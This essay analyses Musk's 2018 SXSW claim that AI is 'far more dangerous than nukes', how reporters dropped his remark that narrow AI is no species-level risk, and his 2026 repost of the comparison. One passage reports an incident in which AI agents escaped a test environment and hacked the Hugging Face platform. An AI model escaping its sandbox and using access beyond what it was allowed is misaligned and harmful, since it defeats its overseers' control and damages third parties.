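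Part of the essay is out of date. It dismissed larger dangers because existing AI only executed specific tasks and had little access to infrastructure, but AI agents now run code and deal with banks on their users' behalf. The essay's conclusion about lost skills does not depend on that premise, and it is compatible with much of what Kasirzadeh fears, because people with poor judgment and little trust in one another would handle a blackout badly. But lost skills would amount to an existential catastrophe only if the loss were drastic and permanent, and people can relearn skills such as judging a loan application.

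### The premise that carries the most weight

Nearly all of these objections concern what people can do with narrow tools, and none involves a narrow system that defeats humanity by itself. The argument therefore depends most on a premise Musk did not defend, that people with such tools cannot destroy the species or permanently ruin its prospects.

The premise is probably true for now, mainly because making a biological weapon still takes skilled laboratory work that a design program cannot do for its user. If machines took over the hands-on work that most of the novices in the trial failed at, the premise could become false even if every AI system involved remained narrow.

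## The nuclear comparison and how the talk was quoted

Most reporters who covered the SXSW session omitted Musk's claim about narrow AI and quoted him as saying that AI is "far more dangerous than nukes". That line is easy to remember, but it leaves out what kind of AI and what kind of danger he meant.

### What "more dangerous" could mean

AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons because its worst outcome is worse, a disaster is more likely, or people control it less carefully.

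Musk's other remarks support the claim about the worst outcome. He thought civilization could recover from the dark age that a third world war might bring, whereas he called superintelligence a risk to the species. But a worse outcome does not easily justify the word "far". If a nuclear war killed 2 billion people and a hostile superintelligence killed all 8 billion, the second toll would be only four times as high, unless one also counts everybody who would have been born later.

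Likelihood can widen that gap or reverse it. The usual way to account for it is to multiply the probability of a disaster by its toll. With the tolls above, a 10 percent chance of nuclear war means 200 million expected deaths, and a 5 percent chance of a hostile superintelligence means 400 million. AI would then be the greater danger despite being less likely to cause a disaster. Musk called superintelligence the "most pressing" crisis, which suggests he thought the danger was fairly near.

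The analogy with warheads is about control. It implies that if private warheads are unacceptable, so is unsupervised work on something more dangerous. In *Elon Musk still thinks a Mars colony will save us*, a report for The Verge, Statt (2018) quoted Musk as going straight from the nukes line to the question "So why do we have no regulatory oversight?" In *Elon Musk Believes AI To Be Far More Dangerous Than Nukes*, for Inverse, von Aue also read the analogy as being about keeping a dangerous technology out of reckless hands.

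So the nuclear analogy supports Musk's complaint about weak oversight, but not the claims that AI has a worse worst case or a higher chance of disaster. Musk assumed that AI was more dangerous in order to argue for a regulator, so the analogy cannot establish that it is. "More dangerous" also cannot mean only "less regulated", because he would then be arguing that AI needs a regulator because it lacks one. He needed separate evidence about severity or likelihood, and he offered the speed of progress at Go and driving.

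Even as an argument about oversight, the analogy is loose. A warhead needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track, and it has no civilian use, so banning private warheads takes nothing useful from the public. AI runs on ordinary computers and has many civilian uses. The warheads most likely to destroy a city belong to governments that are allowed to have them, so banning private warheads leaves most of the nuclear danger in place. Musk offered no detailed scheme, and according to a CIO Dive brief, he admitted that he did not know who should do the regulating.

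### Which AI Musk meant

If "AI" means every AI system, Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons conflicts with his remark about narrow AI. It would absurdly imply that a Go program is more dangerous than a hydrogen bomb, and hardly anyone would consider job losses from narrow AI worse than nuclear war.

The remarks are consistent if "AI" means digital superintelligence. On that reading, narrow AI does limited harm, while superintelligence threatens the species and is therefore worse than nuclear weapons. Musk almost certainly meant this, because he had just called the arrival of superintelligence the biggest existential crisis people face. MedCity News understood him in roughly this way, writing that he was comparing warheads with "runaway" AI.

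Musk used "AI" more broadly when he demanded a regulator. He wanted a public body to confirm that "everyone is developing AI safely", and in 2018 everyone developing AI was developing narrow AI. The two positions are consistent, since a regulator that waited for superintelligence to exist might be too late. But Musk moved between two senses of "AI" within a few sentences, and a listener could easily have missed the change.

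### Can a hypothetical machine outrank real bombs?

In *Why Elon Musk’s Fear of AI Is Misguided*, a 2022 review of Musk's opinions in The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto Romero asked how a "conceptual idea" at some unknown point in the future could be more dangerous than bombs that "could wipe out everything right now".

Musk could reply that danger accumulates over time. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 0.2 percent a year, the chance over fifty years is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10 percent. Suppose superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving within those fifty years and, if it does, a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Its risk over the fifty years is then 12.5 percent, although its risk this year is zero. I invented these numbers to illustrate how a technology nobody has built yet can be the larger danger over a lifetime.

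This reply answers the objection to comparing the two at all, but it does not justify Musk's confidence. Nuclear weapons have a record of use, tests and near misses from which to estimate the risk, whereas every number for superintelligence is a guess. Romero pointed out that when interviewers pressed Musk for details in 2014, he repeatedly answered "I don't know". Someone that uncertain can reasonably say that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but needs better evidence to say it is "far more dangerous".

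Romero mentioned a survey in which one in three researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, thought AI could cause a catastrophe on the level of an all-out nuclear war. This gives some support to the hedged claim but not to the stronger one, because the researchers were judging whether AI could cause such a catastrophe, not whether it was more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

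### From the 2014 tweet to the 2026 repost

Musk hedged his original comparison. According to Emerj, he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a tweet on 3 August 2014, wrote that people need to be "super careful with AI", and added, "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The book's title made clear that he meant superintelligent AI. Romero directed his question about real bombs at this tweet, but Musk had already answered much of it by writing "potentially".

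Musk's hedge began to weaken almost at once. Newcomb (2014) kept it in the headline of an ABC News article, *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, but opened by telling readers that Musk feared AI more than nuclear war. Musk was still fairly cautious in substance when he spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, saying that if he had to guess, AI was probably the biggest existential threat. But he also said that "we are summoning the demon", as Kedmey (2014) reported for Time.

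In 2014 Musk tweeted a recommendation of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In August 2017 he tweeted that AI carried "vastly more risk" than North Korea, which was then testing nuclear missiles. At SXSW in March 2018 he called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", but didn't mention Bostrom's book, which had made clear which kind of AI he meant in 2014. Statt wrote that Musk seemed to be "ratcheting up his rhetoric".

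AlphaGo's victories came between the tweet and the talk, and they might justify part of the change, since fast progress at Go is some reason to expect superintelligence sooner. But the danger depends just as much on whether a superintelligence would be hostile or hard to control, and progress at Go is not evidence that it would be.

The tweet came up again in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Amodei was worried about AI that improves itself faster than companies can learn to control it. Wheatley (2026) explained in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that he wanted longer gaps between major advances, not a halt, so that developers would have time to test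 each model. His examples included an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Musk agreed within hours, and Bates (2026) quoted his reply in the headline of the Irish Examiner article *'Dario is right'*. Musk also drew attention to his 2014 tweet, noting that it was 12 years old. The evidence for this second post is weaker than for the first. Карымова (2026), in *Маск напомнил о своем давнем предупреждении об угрозе искусственного интеллекта* for the Russian state outlet Vesti, described it as a repost. Sputnik's *马斯克再次提醒：AI比核武器更危险* (2026), also from Russian state media, described it as a reply to the old tweet.

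The Colombian newsmagazine Semana is independent of both. Its article *Elon Musk vuelve a alertar sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) confirms that Musk revived a twelve-year-old post about AI and nuclear weapons, but its quotation differs from the tweet. In Semana's version, Musk wrote that, in his opinion, artificial general intelligence poses a significantly greater risk than nuclear weapons. Semana may have combined two posts. If Musk did write those words, they are clearer than the SXSW line because they specify the kind of AI. They also set a lower threshold, since general intelligence need not be superintelligence.

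The repost applied the comparison to a different situation. In 2014 Musk was recommending a book about hypothetical machines, whereas the 2026 argument was partly about agents that companies had already built, which were too versatile to be narrow AI but were not superintelligent. According to Legum's *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026), Musk said on a podcast two days after Amodei's essay that the danger of AI was "very significant at this point". He added that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "we should believe them". By then he was worried about AI that fits neither category in his 2018 division between narrow AI and superintelligence.

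### What reporters kept in 2018

Syrmopoulos quoted the narrow-AI remark in full under a headline about nukes, and Engadget paraphrased it just before quoting the nuclear comparison. The remark is missing from the reports by Statt, von Aue, Lepitak (in The Drum), MedCity News and The Irish Times, and from CIO Dive's brief, which drew on other outlets. It is also missing from Spaceship's edited transcript and from Zipkin's (2018) list of quotations for Entrepreneur, *7 Weird and Wild Things Elon Musk Said at SXSW*.

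| Account | Narrow AI | Superintelligence | Nuclear comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syrmopoulos | Quoted | Quoted | Nukes and warheads |
| Engadget | Paraphrased | Paraphrased | Nukes and warheads |
| MedCity News | Absent | Quoted | Nukes and warheads |
| von Aue | Absent | Quoted | Nukes and warheads |
| Spaceship | Absent | Quoted | Nukes and warheads |
| Zipkin | Absent | Quoted | Nukes |
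| CIO Dive | Absent | Quoted | Nukes |
| Statt | Absent | Absent | Nukes |
| Lepitak | Absent | Absent | Warheads |
| The Irish Times | Absent | Absent | Warheads |

Seven of these ten accounts mention superintelligence, so an attentive reader could work out what Musk feared most. But readers mostly did not learn that he had said narrow AI, the kind they already used, was "not a species-level risk".

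The omission mattered most when the readers bought or worked with narrow AI. MedCity News, which covers the healthcare business, begins its article by calling AI the "hottest healthcare buzzword." It then turns to Musk's alarm and discusses AlphaGo, AlphaZero and self-driving cars before reaching his nuclear comparison. A hospital manager could reasonably have concluded that Musk was warning about software that reads X-rays.

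Zipkin's version has the opposite fault. She used an ellipsis to join the sentence about superintelligence to the line about nukes, which makes it fairly clear what "AI" means. But she cut Musk's remarks about warheads and a regulator, which reduced his argument for oversight to a statement of fear. The Irish Times kept that argument but left out superintelligence. In its compressed quotation, Musk says that AI is a greater threat than nuclear arms, yet nobody would let just anyone build a warhead.

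Some writers supplied their own account of the danger. Von Aue wrote that the public might be at risk if people misused or misunderstood the technology, which is a reasonable worry about narrow AI but not the one Musk described. CIO Dive moved from Musk's warning to biased data and an estimate that AI would disrupt 1.4 million American jobs by 2026. Its readers would not have known that Musk had also mentioned lost jobs and ranked them well below the danger he was warning about.

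Lepitak ended with an opposing view from the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who had said earlier in the festival that AI would do only good if people used it with that intention. O'Reilly was talking about AI as a tool, and Musk might have accepted much of what he said for narrow AI. But Musk feared a machine whose behavior does not depend on its users' good intentions. Without the distinction between narrow AI and such a machine, the two men seem to contradict each other more directly than they did.

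Fortune (2018), Axios' *Elon Musk has a mission beyond Mars* (2018) and Statt all led with Mars rather than AI. The shorter reports did not misquote Musk by leaving out the narrow-AI sentence. A reporter with a few hundred words for an 80-minute session has to leave out nearly everything, and that sentence was the least surprising thing he said about AI.

### The charge that Musk neglected present harms

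The same omission affected a more careful argument four years later, in Romero's review. He quoted Musk's SXSW remarks about the experts, being scared and nukes, but not the one about narrow AI, and then complained that Musk "seems to care mainly about distant existential risks". Romero was more worried about automation that outpaces governments' plans for displaced workers, recommendation systems that harm young people, biased facial recognition, deliberate misuse and a flood of false content.

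The missing sentence is a partial answer to this. In the same talk, Musk named dislocation, lost jobs and better weapons, so he had not overlooked present harms. Romero credited him with supporting a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a response to lost jobs, but he could have added that Musk had publicly separated these problems from the existential one, as Romero wanted readers to do.

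But the sentence also supports Romero's criticism better than anything Romero quoted. Musk listed the harms of narrow AI to rank them lower, and finished the list with "that sort of thing". In the printed accounts of the session, he proposed nothing to deal with them. Romero thought that people with Musk's outlook may care about such problems but find them insignificant next to the survival of the species, and Musk came close to saying so in the narrow-AI remark.

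Romero went too far in attributing this outlook to concern for the trillions of people who might live in the future. Musk did not use that argument at SXSW, and he did not need it, since a threat to everyone now alive is enough to justify alarm. Their real disagreement was about how soon superintelligence might come. Romero accepted that the threat could be "centuries far in the future", in which case neglecting people whom AI harms today would be hard to defend. On Musk's much shorter timetable, superintelligence would threaten largely the same people whom AI harms today.

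Others have made a similar complaint without mentioning Musk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. The statement avoids the problem with Musk's comparison because it does not rank the dangers, but Dhanya Sridhar and other researchers argued in Noema that talk of extinction could distract regulators from more immediate harms. That is a risk, but it depends on how regulators respond to the warning. The power to inspect AI companies, which Musk asked for, would also help against biased or unsafe narrow systems.

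### The narrow-AI line after 2018

Writers continued to quote the nuclear line. Romero built part of his history of Musk's warnings on it, and Analytics India Magazine included it in a list of Musk's top ten quotations about AI. Few repeated the narrow-AI line, though Torque News paraphrased it in 2021 and Syrmopoulos's article remained online. A web search finds no later book or academic paper that quotes the exact sentence, although it could miss a book whose text is not online.

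Anyone who wants to quote the talk briefly can still be fair to both remarks. It is better not to insert "superintelligent" before "AI" in the nuclear line, because Musk did not say it, and better not to imply which remark came first, because the printed reports disagree. Something like this would do:

Musk said narrow AI "is not a fundamental, species-level risk, but digital super-intelligence is". In the same talk, he said "AI is far more dangerous than nukes".
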